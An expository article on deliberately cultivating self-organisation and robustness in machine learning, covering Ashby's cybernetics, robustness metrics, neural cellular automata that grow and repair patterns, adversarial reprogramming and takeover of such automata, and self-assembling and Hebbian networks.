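# Deliberately cultivating self-organisation and robustness in machine learning systems

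## What self-organisation and robustness mean in machine learning

Self-organisation is global order that arises from interactions among the parts of a system, where each part acts on local information and no part directs the whole. Birds form flocks this way, and molecules form crystals. Robustness is how well a system maintains a specified behaviour under a specified set of changes, or perturbations. An animal's body has a good deal of both, since it grows from one cell without central direction and heals its own wounds. Most machine-learning systems have less of both, and some researchers deliberately try to build in more, drawing on biology and the cybernetics of the 1940s. They hope these systems will keep working when parts fail or the surroundings change. Such systems are not necessarily safer, because a mechanism that preserves good behaviour can also preserve bad behaviour.

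### How a network gets its weights

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. The weights determine what the network does, so two networks with identical wiring but different weights can behave in unrelated ways. A large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, has billions of weights.

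A training algorithm sets these weights to meet an objective the designer chooses, usually to minimise a number (the loss) that measures how badly the network does its task. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the standard objective as the average of ℓ(h(x), y) over many examples, where x is an input, y the right answer, h(x) the network's answer and ℓ the penalty for the mismatch. Gradient descent lowers this average in steps. At each step, it uses calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, then shifts each weight slightly downhill.

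An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, gives each a score called its fitness, replaces the low scorers with randomly altered copies of the high scorers, and repeats. Since it needs only a score, it can search over things that have no slope to follow, such as wiring diagrams. An evolution strategy is a closely related method that scores many randomly altered copies of one network's weights and moves the weights towards the better copies.

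### Ashby and the attractor

The idea of a self-organising machine comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Ashby used the term in the title of a 1947 paper, which the notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* calls the first sustained use in print. The entry *Self-Organizing System* in Principia Cybernetica, an online encyclopedia of the field, instead traces the term to a 1954 paper by Farley and Clark.

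Ashby argued that a machine whose next state depends only on its present one will, if left alone, eventually reach a state or cycle of states that it does not leave. This is now called an attractor, meaning a state or set of states to which the system returns from nearby. Most of the machine's possible states lie outside the attractor, so the machine goes from many possibilities to few as it reaches it. Ashby counted this as selection in a perfectly objective sense, since the machine leaves some states and stays in others. In a passage reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, he wrote that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection".

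He also built one, the homeostat, from four linked electrical units. When a disturbance pushed it out of its stable range, it kept resetting its own connections at random until a new set kept it stable. Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), stresses that the layer that randomised the connections did all the reorganising, and that the device had no innate tendency to change itself.

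Once a system has settled into an attractor, each part keeps its state because the others keep theirs. *How can we think the complex?* describes the components as having adapted to each other, so that only the interactions that let the configuration last remain. It adds that before the system settles, a tiny disturbance can decide which of two very different attractors it enters, while afterwards even major disturbances have little or no effect. This asymmetry matters a great deal for training, but the second claim is too strong. Every attractor has a basin, the set of states that lead back to it, and a disturbance that pushes the system out of the basin sends it somewhere else. Ashby also overstated his case, because some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states and never settle, as *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* points out.

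An attractor need not be useful to the people who built the machine. A jammed lift, for example, is in an attractor. Ashby saw this, and remarked that almost any system counts as self-organising if we call its attractor "organised". Gershenson and Heylighen make a related point in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, using a toy system with four fine-grained states. The states' probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 at the start and 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 later, so the system's entropy, the usual measure of disorder, rises from 1.72 to 1.97 bits. But if we lump the first two states together and the last two together, the probabilities go from an even split to 0.4 and 0.6, and entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97. The same change therefore reduces order at the fine level and increases it at the coarse one. The observer chooses the level, and also decides what the system is for.

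By 1962 Ashby had concluded that no machine can self-organise alone, if self-organising means "changing from a bad way of behaving to a good" (quoted in *More on self-organisation varieties*). He defined a machine's organisation as the rule that takes its present state to its next one. If that rule appears to change with the machine's own state, the rule and the way it changes together form a longer rule that stays fixed. If something outside the machine changes the rule, the outside thing did the organising. A machine can therefore only look self-organising when it is coupled to another machine, and the good behaviour belongs to the pair. For a neural network, the other machine is the training procedure, with an objective that somebody chose.

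In *Self-Organizing Systems*, Gershenson (2024) offers a working notion of self-organisation rather than a definition: describing a system as self-organising is useful when its elements interact to produce a global function or behaviour. This excludes systems in which a few elements control the rest, and systems that only split a job into pieces that never need to interact, such as a thousand computers each checking its own share of a list.

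### Two ways to score robustness

*The bottom–up approach to defining life* distinguishes homeostasis, which preserves a system's state, from robustness, which preserves its function. A network can lose units and still give the right answers, even if its internal states are quite different afterwards. Returning to an attractor is not enough to make a network robust, because it can return to a state in which it gives wrong answers.

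Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation between four things: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes to the modifier, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. The target is robust if no change within the domain moves it further than the tolerance allows. Calling a system robust conveys very little unless these are specified. The right tolerance depends on the use. In their example, a model that supports clinical decisions gets much less tolerance than one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

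Their definition gives a yes or a no. For a score, let F(p) be the system's performance under perturbation p, and F(0) its performance when nothing has happened to it. The average form is

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[F(p)]}{F(0)}$$

that is, expected performance under perturbation as a share of unperturbed performance. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed a measure of this type for living cells. *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks* sets it out as an integral over perturbations, each weighted by its probability. The worst-case form is

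$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_{p \in P} F(p)$$

the lowest performance anywhere in the set P of perturbations.

Average and worst-case robustness can disagree badly. Suppose a network of 1,000 units classifies images with 90% accuracy, and the perturbations are the 1,000 ways of removing one unit. Removing any of 999 units changes nothing, but the last is a bottleneck, and removing it drops accuracy to 9%. Average accuracy under damage is 89.92%, so the average score is 0.999, which looks like near-perfect robustness even though the worst case is 9%. In a second network, also 90% accurate, the loss of any unit reduces accuracy to 81%. Its average score is only 0.9, but its worst case is 81%. Someone who expects rare, random faults should prefer the first network, while someone who expects an opponent who knows where the bottleneck is should prefer the second.

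Robey and colleagues propose a compromise between the two, called probabilistic robustness. It ignores a chosen fraction ρ of perturbations, the most damaging ones, and scores the system on the worst of the rest. The first network above scores 90% accuracy with ρ at 1%, which excludes the bottleneck, but only 9% with ρ at 0.05%, which includes it. They developed the idea for small changes to inputs, where training against the worst case tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary data and training on averaged random noise leaves networks fragile. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they aimed for robustness to 99% of the allowed changes, and their method beat every alternative they tried by six percentage points. However, probabilistic robustness sets no limit on how much damage the ignored perturbations can do.

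The worst case in a published robustness score is normally the worst that somebody found, because testers cannot try every change. They can remove 1,000 units one at a time, but those units form 499,500 pairs, and an image can be changed in endless ways. A system can also keep producing a performance figure after losing the function the figure is meant to measure. *Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems* mentions an organism that can no longer control its temperature and takes on the temperature of its surroundings, which a thermometer can still measure. Similarly, a damaged diagnostic network that answers "healthy" to everything will score 95% in a population where 95% are healthy.

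Hornischer (2026) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that requiring robustness on every input is too strong a demand. Consider a classifier of handwritten digits that, whenever it labels an image a 2, must also label every image within some fixed small distance a 2. Suppose any realistic image can be morphed into any other through realistic images. Starting from a 2 and moving in steps smaller than the fixed distance, the classifier must label each successive image a 2, even when it reaches an obvious 7. Only a classifier that labels everything a 2, or nothing, can meet the requirement. The morphing assumption is open to doubt, and Hornischer's main theorem replaces it with more general principles. He finds a fixed margin for all inputs too strong and a margin that may shrink without limit from input to input too weak, but considers a probabilistic version a promising start.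 If the morphing assumption holds, certificates, which are mathematical guarantees that an output cannot change within a stated bound, cannot cover every input.

### Five kinds of perturbation

The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) found that robustness is ill-defined in the literature, with different subfields using the word for different things. Specifying the perturbation removes much of the confusion, and five kinds of perturbation cover most of the work on cultivated robustness.

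A system can lose a part, as when a unit, a layer, a robot's leg or a whole agent in a team stops working. Researchers imitate this by ablation, which means removing or silencing part of a network to see what changes. A hardware fault, rounding to save memory, or a mutation in an evolutionary algorithm can instead alter a network's weights while leaving every part in place.

The next two kinds affect the network's inputs rather than the network itself. The first is unfamiliar inputs, which arise when the world differs from the training data. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that graded diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists did, but in a field study in Thailand could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor light. Nobody had caused this failure deliberately. The second kind is inputs chosen by an attacker, which can be far less conspicuous.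 For example, a small sticker on a stop sign can make a model read it as a speed limit. Average scores work reasonably well for measuring robustness to poor light, but they are misleading for attacks because an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

The fifth kind, further training (or fine-tuning), also changes the weights, but in a direction set by an objective. A behaviour may therefore survive a lot of random noise in the weights and still disappear after a short run of gradient descent aimed at removing it. Whether robustness is desirable is also least clear for this kind, because a developer wants a model's refusal to help with weapons to survive retraining by strangers, but also wants to be able to train away the model's mistakes.

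A score for one kind of robustness cannot be converted into a score for another. Biologists who model gene networks routinely measure the kinds separately. For example, *On the contributions of topological features to transcriptional regulatory network robustness* tests each network separately against deleted genes, changed parameters and changed starting conditions, with 100 random perturbations of each type.

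Robustness, the capacity to keep present behaviour, is also distinct from evolvability, the capacity to produce useful new variants. Suppose we make 100 copies of each of two networks and randomly alter the weights of every copy. All the copies of the first network perform exactly as the original did. Of the second network's copies, 90 perform worse than the original, seven perform the same and three perform better. The first network is more robust to altered weights, but an evolutionary algorithm can improve only the second in a single step.

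### What it means to cultivate a system

A designer cultivates self-organisation and robustness by setting the conditions from which structure emerges, without specifying what each part should do. These conditions may be local rules, as in neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all run the same small learned network. They may also be selection pressures in an evolutionary algorithm, or damage during training, such as switching off random units so that the rest have to work without them.

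Researchers disagree about how far the designer should fix the result. Gershenson and Heylighen argue that the purpose of an artificial self-organising system should emerge from the interactions rather than be explicitly designed. They recommend this approach where nobody can foresee all the problems the system will meet, and accept that in many cases it is the wrong one. Researchers in guided self-organisation, which *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) reviews, instead look for dynamics that lead to attractors chosen beforehand. That is closer to what anyone worried about safety would want, but it is harder because, as *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) notes, the system will not always naturally settle into the desired configuration.

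Ordinary training already involves some self-organisation. No engineer assigns jobs to the units of an image classifier, and Gershenson observes that adjustments to local weights reduce its errors. He leaves open whether it helps to describe language models as self-organising. One good reason to hesitate is that under gradient descent every adjustment follows from one global loss, whose slopes the algorithm computes by working backwards through the whole network. The parts therefore do not act on local information alone. Ordinary training and deliberate cultivation differ in degree, partly in how much each unit's change depends on a central signal and partly in what happens after training ends. The weights of most networks are then frozen, and a damaged network can compensate only with what training left in it, whereas a system whose local rules keep running may be able to rebuild what it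 lost.

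## Local rules that learn to grow and repair a pattern

Neural cellular automata are among the simplest learned systems that can rebuild parts they lose. In a cellular automaton, each cell computes its next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam devised cellular automata in the 1940s, and for decades people either wrote the rules by hand or searched for them with evolutionary algorithms. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) replaced the rule with a small neural network and trained it by gradient descent until it could grow pictures, such as a lizard, from a single cell. Most later work uses their design with small changes.

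### One step of the automaton

Each cell holds 16 numbers, called channels. Three give its colour, and a fourth, alpha, gives its opacity and marks whether the cell is alive. Training determines whether the other twelve serve as memory, signals to neighbours or something else. Growth starts from one seed cell in the middle of an empty grid.

At every step, each cell first reads the 3 × 3 block of cells centred on it. Two fixed filters estimate how steeply each of the 16 channels rises from left to right and from top to bottom. These 32 slopes and the cell's own 16 channel values form a list of 48 numbers.

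The list goes into the shared network, which has about 8,000 weights and one hidden layer of 128 units. The network outputs 16 numbers, one change for each channel. Its last layer starts at zero, so an untrained automaton does nothing.

Each cell then applies its change with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays as it was. Mordvintsev and colleagues added this random timing because a shared clock would be a form of central control, which living tissue lacks.

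The step ends with a test for life. A cell counts as living if its own alpha, or that of any of its eight neighbours, is above 0.1. The program sets all the channels of every other cell back to zero, so empty cells cannot store anything, and the pattern can spread by at most one cell per step. In symbols,

$$s_i(t+1) = a_i(t)\,\bigl[s_i(t) + m_i(t)\, f_\theta(p_i(t))\bigr]$$

where s is the state of cell i, p is its list of 48 numbers, f is the shared network with weights θ, m is the coin flip (0 or 1) and a is the test for life (0 or 1).

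To train the weights, Mordvintsev and colleagues ran the automaton for a random number of steps T between 64 and 96, then compared the colour and alpha of every cell with a target picture y of 40 × 40 pixels:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \bigl\lVert s_i^{\text{colour, alpha}}(T) - y_i \bigr\rVert^2$$

Gradient descent trains the automaton as one deep network in which each step is a layer and all layers share the same weights. The training signal is as global as in any other network, but the trained rule is local. No cell has access to the target picture when the automaton runs, and the information needed to produce the lizard is in the weights.

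The two filters also give every cell the same left and up, which is global information. When Mordvintsev and colleagues rotated the filters, the same weights grew a rotated lizard without retraining.

### Growing, persisting and regenerating

A rule trained only to grow a pattern produces the right picture on time, but its behaviour afterwards varies widely. Some patterns faded away, some kept growing without limit, and a few happened to be nearly stable. The loss covered only steps 64 to 96, so training did not penalise what came later.

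Running the automaton for much longer during training and applying the loss repeatedly could solve this problem, but it would take a lot of memory because gradient descent needs the states from every step. Mordvintsev and colleagues used less memory by keeping a pool of 1,024 grids, all of them single seeds at first. Each round of training drew 32 grids, replaced the worst of them with a fresh seed, ran all 32 for another 64 to 96 steps, adjusted the weights and put the end states back into the pool. A grid could go through many rounds, but the computer never had to store more than 96 steps at once. If the replaced grid were chosen at random, a grid would last 32 draws on average, or about 2,500 steps.

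Early in training, the pool fills with half-grown and misshapen lizards, and the loss trains the rule to turn them into the target lizard. Later the pool holds mostly finished lizards, so the rule learns to keep them unchanged. A rule that does both makes the target an attractor. The fresh seed in every batch keeps the rule able to grow a lizard from the start.

These persistent patterns had some capacity for self-repair, although nobody had trained them for it. Mordvintsev and colleagues grew three of them for 100 steps, then cut away different halves or a square from the centre. The lizard regrew quite well and the others only in part. This may be because a misshapen lizard from the pool looks much like a damaged one, so training for persistence incidentally trains some repair too. But the same training can also produce a pattern that does not respond to damage, grows uncontrollably or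 destroys itself, especially after severe damage.

To make repair reliable, *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* added damage to the training pool. In each batch of eight grids, the worst was replaced with a seed and a random circle was erased from each of the three best, so the rule also had to restore the lizard from damaged states. This enlarges the attractor's basin. The resulting models repaired damage much better and also coped with rectangular cuts, which were not used in training.

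### What happens around a wound

Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, measured how the cells of a damaged lizard affect one another. They trained eight models with damage, each with about 500 living cells, then erased a disc with a radius of five cells every 500 steps. They used transfer entropy, which measures how much a cell's present state improves a prediction of its neighbour's next state beyond what the neighbour's own present state provides.

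In an undamaged lizard, the net flow of information ran outwards from a few unusually active spots. During the first 20 steps after damage, the flow just beyond the edge of the wound turned inwards, while further away it still ran outwards. This fits with nearby cells correcting the damage as its effects spread to the rest of the body. But neighbouring cells read overlapping parts of the grid, so one cell's state can predict another's without influencing it. Masumori and colleagues therefore do not treat the flows as proof of causation.

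They got better evidence from another experiment, in which cells within a chosen distance of the wound could update freely, while cells further out could make large changes but not small ones (an average of 0.01 or less per channel). Repair was significantly worse until the free zone reached a radius of 14 cells, which included about 74% of the living cells. Repairing a small wound therefore involves most of the body. With only eight models, the test could have missed a weak effect at larger distances, so the true share may be higher.

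Even when the lizard is intact and its picture is stable, its hidden channels keep changing slightly and repeatedly return to similar states, so the attractor is a set of states rather than a single one. Masumori and colleagues suggest that persistence training creates the basin and damage training only widens it. This would explain why the lizard healed without damage training, but they trained all their own models with damage and so did not test the idea directly.

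### Repairing bodies, controllers and digits

A picture has no function, so regrowing one is little evidence that an automaton can restore a function. In *Severe Damage Recovery in Evolving Soft Robots through Differentiable Programming*, Horibe, Walker and colleagues (2021) grew simulated robots instead. The robots' bodies consist of small cubes, or voxels, some of which swell and shrink rhythmically like muscle. An evolutionary algorithm first found bodies, up to 9 × 9 × 9 voxels in size, that moved well. The researchers chose three of them and trained one automaton for each, with a pool and with damage, to grow the body and regrow it. They then cut away several layers of voxels from one side at a time and let the automaton run. The table shows how far each robot travelled after the cut and after regrowth, as a share of the original's distance.

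| Side removed | Biped | Tripod | Multiped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 67% → 98% | 5% → 100% | 12% → 98% |
| Right | 17% → 98% | 14% → 100% | 3% → 43% |
| Top | 9% → 100% | 22% → 100% | 10% → 25% |
| Bottom | 1% → 103% | 22% → 100% | 3% → 95% |
| Front | 23% → 94% | 16% → 100% | 15% → 83% |
| Back | 1% → 93% | 12% → 100% | 10% → 97% |

In 16 of the 18 cases the robot regained more than 80% of its movement. The training loss measured shape, and recovering nearly all of the shape did not always restore movement. Both failures were the Multiped, which recovered 99.1% of its shape after the cut on the right and 97.9% after the cut on top, but collapsed because a few voxels were misplaced. In an earlier version, whose repair rule came from an evolutionary algorithm, the Tripod recovered all but one of 729 voxels but only 45% of its movement, apparently because the missing voxel had kept it from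 spinning.

Variengien, Pontes-Filho and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Self-Organized Control*, trained an automaton directly on a function, balancing a pole on a cart. This is a standard toy problem in which a controller pushes the cart left or right. They used a grid of 32 × 32 cells and a rule with 1,854 parameters. Eight input cells received the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, two cells for each measurement. After 50 to 60 steps, the output cell with the larger value, out of two, determined the push. They based the training loss on the reward for keeping the pole up, and overwrote a circle of cells with random values in half of the grids in the pool.

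Without damage, the trained automaton balanced the pole for an average of 13,273 time steps over 100 runs, although individual runs varied greatly. When damage struck just after every second input on average, as in training, the average fell to 2,598. It fell to 392 when damage came half as often but could strike at any moment, including just before the readout, which left no time for repair. An automaton that eventually repairs all damage can therefore still fail if its output is needed before the repair is complete.

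Having two input cells per measurement also helped less than one might expect. With noise and damage present, the controller averaged about 740 steps. Deleting one of the two cells for the pole's angle made little difference (925 steps), but deleting the other cut the average to 54. The rule depended heavily on one of two supposedly interchangeable cells. Variengien and colleagues ran these tests on a single trained model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

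In *Conditional Morphogenesis*, Sakour (2025) trained one rule with 10,048 parameters to grow all ten handwritten digits on a 28 × 28 grid. Every cell receives a code for the desired digit at every step. Sakour deleted a random half of the active pixels from finished digits, and the automaton restored them almost perfectly in 48 steps, without a sample pool or any training on damage. In one respect this is easier than regrowing half a lizard, because when pixels vanish at random, nearly every missing cell still has living neighbours. For a cell with eight active neighbours, the chance of losing all of them is 1 in 256. The cells also still receive the digit's code during repair, so they do not have to infer which digit to restore.

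A separate image classifier recognised 96.3% of 1,000 undamaged digits grown by Sakour's rule. Most of the errors were 1s classified as 8s, which happened to about 30% of the 1s. Forming a 1 requires limited sideways growth, and random timing sometimes let the cells grow too far. But the randomness was also useful, since the digits came out blurred when Sakour switched it off in the trained model.

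### Steering a growing pattern

An ordinary neural cellular automaton has one target, fixed in its weights. Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi made the target adjustable in *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata* (2022). A small extra network, trained together with the rule, turns a goal such as "move left" into a list of numbers, and the program adds this list to the hidden channels of every living cell at every step. One automaton learned to turn any of ten emojis into any other. Another, trained on a grid of only 64 × 64 cells, grew a salamander that a person could steer around a 192 × 192 grid for thousands of steps.

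The steering still works to some extent when some cells don't update. All the cells updated at each step during training, but when only 75% did, the salamander still moved and kept its rough shape. With 25% to 50%, it lost some of its shape and only crept in the right direction. However, a central source chooses the outcome by sending the same signal to every cell, and the local rule fills in the details, so the system is no longer self-organising in the strict sense.

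Guidance can also go into the starting state. Animal embryos start with chemical gradients that the mother lays down in the egg, which cells use to sense roughly where they are. Montero, Najarro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation*, imitated this with a network that sets each cell's initial colour and alpha from its coordinates. They trained it jointly with a shared local rule on 20 emojis. The network learned starting patterns from which the automaton could reach the target more easily. These patterns were not close copies of the targets, even when the network was powerful enough to make better copies.

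Montero and colleagues compared this design with a goal-guided automaton. They trained both with each cell updating 75% of the time, then tested them at rates as low as 25%. The scaffolded automaton hardly got worse, while the goal-guided one soon broke down. They argue that a goal-guided cell must learn its position from signals relayed across the grid, which unreliable cells disrupt, whereas a scaffolded cell has that information from the start. This advantage depended on training with unreliable cells, and both designs coped badly with them if every cell had updated at every step in training. The tests covered only cells that skip updates, so they don't show whether scaffolding helps when cells are missing. Scaffolding also stored more patterns with a similar number of parameters (about 1,400 against 1,500). Montero and colleagues had hoped it would also increase evolvability by making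 similar patterns easier to reach, but found the results underwhelming.

A third way to steer is to change the rule itself by a small amount. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, looked for what they call regulatory handles, directions in the space of weights that change one feature of the grown pattern. They replaced a weight matrix W₀ by

$$W = W_0 + \beta\, a\, b^{\mathsf T}$$

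where a and b are single lists of numbers and β sets the strength of the change. For their network of 12,416 parameters, such a change to both layers takes only 320 numbers, or 2.6% of the total. They trained one handle for width and one for height on a picture of a blue fish. The same two handles then stretched and shrank a lizard and a fire extinguisher without further training, provided that these automata shared the fish's base weights.

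Hartl and colleagues also trained automata for about 25,000 emojis on the same base. By comparing their weights, they found handles that draw a black outline around a pattern or split it in two. These handles have side effects, and the one for outlines also shrinks the pattern. They also looked for a handle that would give regeneration to automata that lacked it, which matters more for robustness, but found none that worked in general. Designers can easily adjust a pattern's size from outside, but so far they have to train repair into each system.

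### Drift, breakdown and takeover

Even automata trained with a pool can break down in conditions that training left out. In *Identity Increases Stability of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold (2025) grew two geckos close together, using rules that had each been trained to grow a single gecko on an empty grid. The boundaries of the ordinary geckos often broke down, and tumour-like growths sprouted and began to form new geckos. Stovold then added a seventeenth channel and trained every living cell to hold a fixed value in it to mark identity. Over 1,680 pairs, split between the ordinary design and two versions of the new one, the marked geckos kept their shape more consistently. A single value shared by all geckos was enough, so the benefit cannot depend on telling one gecko from another. Some of the marked geckos even moved out of each other's way without being trained to.

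Hartl and colleagues note that these automata are also typically brittle when the weights that define their rule change in an uncoordinated way. Every cell uses the same weights, so an altered weight affects all of them at once and leaves no healthy cells to repair the rest. Such a system may recover from losing half its body much more easily than from a modest error in its 8,000 weights.

The most serious failures come from cells that stay in place and follow a different rule. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) started with an automaton whose cells form the shape of a handwritten digit and exchange signals until they agree on which digit it is. They froze its weights and trained a second rule, running in 10% of the cells, to make all the cells settle on 8 whatever the digit was. This took as few as 2,000 training steps,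 about a hundredth of what the original rule had needed. After training, altering 1% of the cells was often enough. When they removed the altered cells, the remaining cells returned to the right answer for most of the digits, but not all.

The lizard was much harder to redirect. When 10% of the cells were altered to remove the tail, it sometimes vanished, sometimes only shrank, and sometimes the whole pattern became unstable. Altering 10% had no effect when the aim was to turn the lizard red. Turning it red required altering 60% of the cells, and the red lizard still did not last.

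Randazzo and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference. When somebody redraws a 1 as a 7, nothing changes near the cells in the shared lower stroke, yet their classification must change. Training therefore makes them rely on signals from distant cells, and false signals can spread the same way. A lizard cell never has to become part of another pattern. If this explanation is right, automata that can produce many patterns on request should be easier to hijack than automata with one fixed pattern. Randazzo and colleagues suspect this but did not test it.

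In both cases the weakness is in how cells use their neighbours. A cell reads the numbers next to it but cannot check which rule produced them. Repair depends on cells working this way, because a cell regrowing in a wound takes its state from the cells around it. If those states are wrong in a consistent way, the same process builds the wrong pattern. Training on erased circles does not prepare a rule for altered cells, because an erased cell sends no misleading signal and soon regrows under the original rule, while an altered cell sends one at every step.

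Randazzo and colleagues also redirected the lizard without changing any cell's rule. At every step they multiplied the 16 numbers of every living cell by the same fixed 16 × 16 matrix, which strengthened some combinations of channels and weakened others. With suitable matrices, they grew lizards that were red or blue, or lacked a tail or legs. Removing the head worked less well, since other details disappeared with it. The ordinary lizard returned once the attack stopped. Technically, the attack is close to the method that steers a goal-guided automaton, and the difference is mostly in who chooses the signal. Sudhakaran and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of their method.

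In *Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata*, Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues (2022) allowed altered cells to multiply and replace the original ones. Each kind of cell could grow only next to mature cells of its own kind, and neither could switch the other off directly. But a cell read only the combined alpha of both kinds, so it could not easily tell them apart. The training loss for the altered cells penalised every surviving original cell, so they learned to produce states that made the original cells shut themselves down, and then grew into the space. In separate tests, a randomly placed 2 × 2 square of altered cells took over a whole lizard and turned it red, took over a lizard and removed its tail, and turned a bug into a butterfly. Four cells are 0.8% of a 500-cell lizard, the size Masumori and colleagues used. After a takeover no original cells are left, so the pattern cannot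 recover in the way the digits and the tailless lizards did.

The same technique can also rescue a pattern. Cavuoti and colleagues took three automata trained only to grow, which would normally decay, and injected cells to keep the pattern stable. For a lizard that decayed around step 200, a 3 × 3 square of these cells was enough. A butterfly that faded at about step 120 needed 3% of its cells replaced, and a firework that exploded at about step 140 needed about half. The injected cells had to take over before the original pattern was gone, and a slow decay gave them more time. But the butterfly decayed sooner than the firework and needed far fewer replacements, so time alone does not explain the results, and an exploding pattern seems to be harder to stabilise than a fading one.

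The altered rule can also stay close to the original. When Cavuoti and colleagues penalised changes to the weights, they still found rules that took over the lizard, although smaller starting groups needed larger changes. Detecting a hijacked cell by comparing its weights with a healthy cell's would therefore require looking for small differences.

### The scale reached so far

All of these systems are tiny. The rules that grew the pictures, controlled the cart and formed the digits have roughly 1,400 to 12,500 parameters, and their patterns are a few dozen cells across. *A 211K Parameter Foundation Model* (2026) describes an automaton with 211,000 parameters, which is still thousands of times smaller than a large language model.

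According to *A 211K Parameter Foundation Model*, early work was confined to toy problems because storing every step during training took too much memory and local communication was slow. A signal moves one cell per step, so doubling the width and height of a grid quadruples the number of cells and doubles the number of steps a signal takes to cross it. Training then needs about eight times as much memory. A later training method uses less memory and has allowed more practical applications. But a signal still has to cross the grid one cell at a time, so repair that draws on most of the body, as it did in the lizards of Masumori and colleagues, will take longer in larger bodies.

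## Networks that grow and rewire themselves

A trained cellular automaton can rebuild a picture or a robot's body, but the small network that supplies its rule stays fixed. Some researchers have made the network itself self-organise, either by growing its wiring from a single neuron or by letting its connections keep changing while it works. Both approaches borrow from brains. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections and only about 30,000 active genes to specify them, so the genome must hold rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections.

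### Growing a network from one neuron

In *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023) built a developmental encoding, a compact set of rules from which a network grows. Growth usually starts from one neuron. Each neuron has a state, stored as a list of numbers, and runs a copy of the same three small networks. Together, these three networks make up the neural developmental program.

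In each growth cycle, neurons first send their states to their neighbours, and the first small network updates each state from the incoming messages. The second network uses each neuron's state to decide whether that neuron divides. A new neuron connects to its parent and its parent's neighbours, and inherits its starting state. The third network uses the states of each pair of neurons to set the weight between them, and an optional last step deletes weak connections. After a few cycles, some neurons become inputs and others outputs, and the finished network attempts a task. An evolution strategy uses the network's score to improve the program.

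The messages are less local than they sound, because information from any neuron can reach all the others before any of them decides to divide. In every cycle, the number of message rounds equals the network's diameter, which is the number of links between its two most distant neurons.

A program with 162 parameters grew a network of 10 neurons and 33 connections that balanced a pole on a cart perfectly in 100 trials. Another, with 868 parameters, grew a network of 16 neurons and 78 connections to land a simulated spacecraft. The network averaged 116 points, short of the 200 that counts as solving the task. Both programs are several times larger than the networks they grew, so these experiments don't yet show the compression that makes genomes attractive as a model. Najarro and colleagues expect longer growth to reverse the ratio, but the program cannot yet learn when to stop growing. In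 a version trained by gradient descent, the landing score peaked at 130 with 37 neurons and fell to 110 with 77.

These experiments measured the grown networks' performance but not their resistance to damage. Older work links local interaction to robustness, at least during growth. Rust, Adams and colleagues (1998), in *Evolution of developmental ontogeny for robustly reproducible phenotypes*, evolved programs that grew an artificial retina for detecting edges. When each neuron grew by its own instructions alone, noise during development led to poor results. When neurons could also respond to one another, growing too many connections and then pruning them, the same genes reliably produced a working retina despite the noise. Interaction probably helps because it lets neurons correct for their neighbours' errors. The perturbation was noise during growth, so the result is weak evidence about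 how a finished network would cope with losing a part.

### Rewiring throughout life

A network grown by the original program is fixed once it starts work. In *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks*, Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) extended the program to keep running throughout the network's lifetime. The number of neurons stays constant, at 32 or 64, but the connections can change. At every step, shared rules update the state of each neuron and connection, then give the probability that a missing connection will form or an existing one will disappear. The rules for connections also receive the latest reward, a global signal.

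In one test, an agent had to find food at one end of a five-cell corridor. Whenever it found the food or ran out of time, the food had a 50% chance of switching ends. Some evolved networks formed new connections towards the output for the currently better direction and lost connections to the other output. Plantec and colleagues compared these networks with a control that, like the original program, could change only before the task started, and which could not adapt to the moving food.

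Networks with changeable weights but fixed wiring failed completely at balancing the pole from a random start, while networks that could rewire learned to do it. The rewiring networks had somewhat more parameters (1,854 against 1,468), which may account for part of the difference. On a third task, swinging up a double pendulum, rewiring gave no clear advantage.

Networks did better on their first attempt at balancing the pole when their inputs received random signals for 100 steps beforehand. The evolution strategy tuned these signals, which imitate the spontaneous activity of developing brains. Most of a network's changes happened in a short early period, and in some models the failures coincided with development going off course then. After that period, the networks were very consistent, even over more attempts than they had experienced in training. A fault early in growth may therefore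 do much more harm than the same fault later.

### Connections that change in use

A simpler approach keeps the wiring fixed and lets only the weights change. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, used a more general version of his rule:

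$$\Delta w = \eta\,(A\,x\,y + B\,x + C\,y + D)$$

Δw is the change in one connection's weight at one time step, x is the activity of the sending neuron, and y is the activity of the receiving neuron. A sets how strongly the weight responds to their joint activity, B and C set how it responds to each neuron separately, and D adds a constant positive or negative amount. The learning rate η scales the whole change. Each connection has its own five coefficients.

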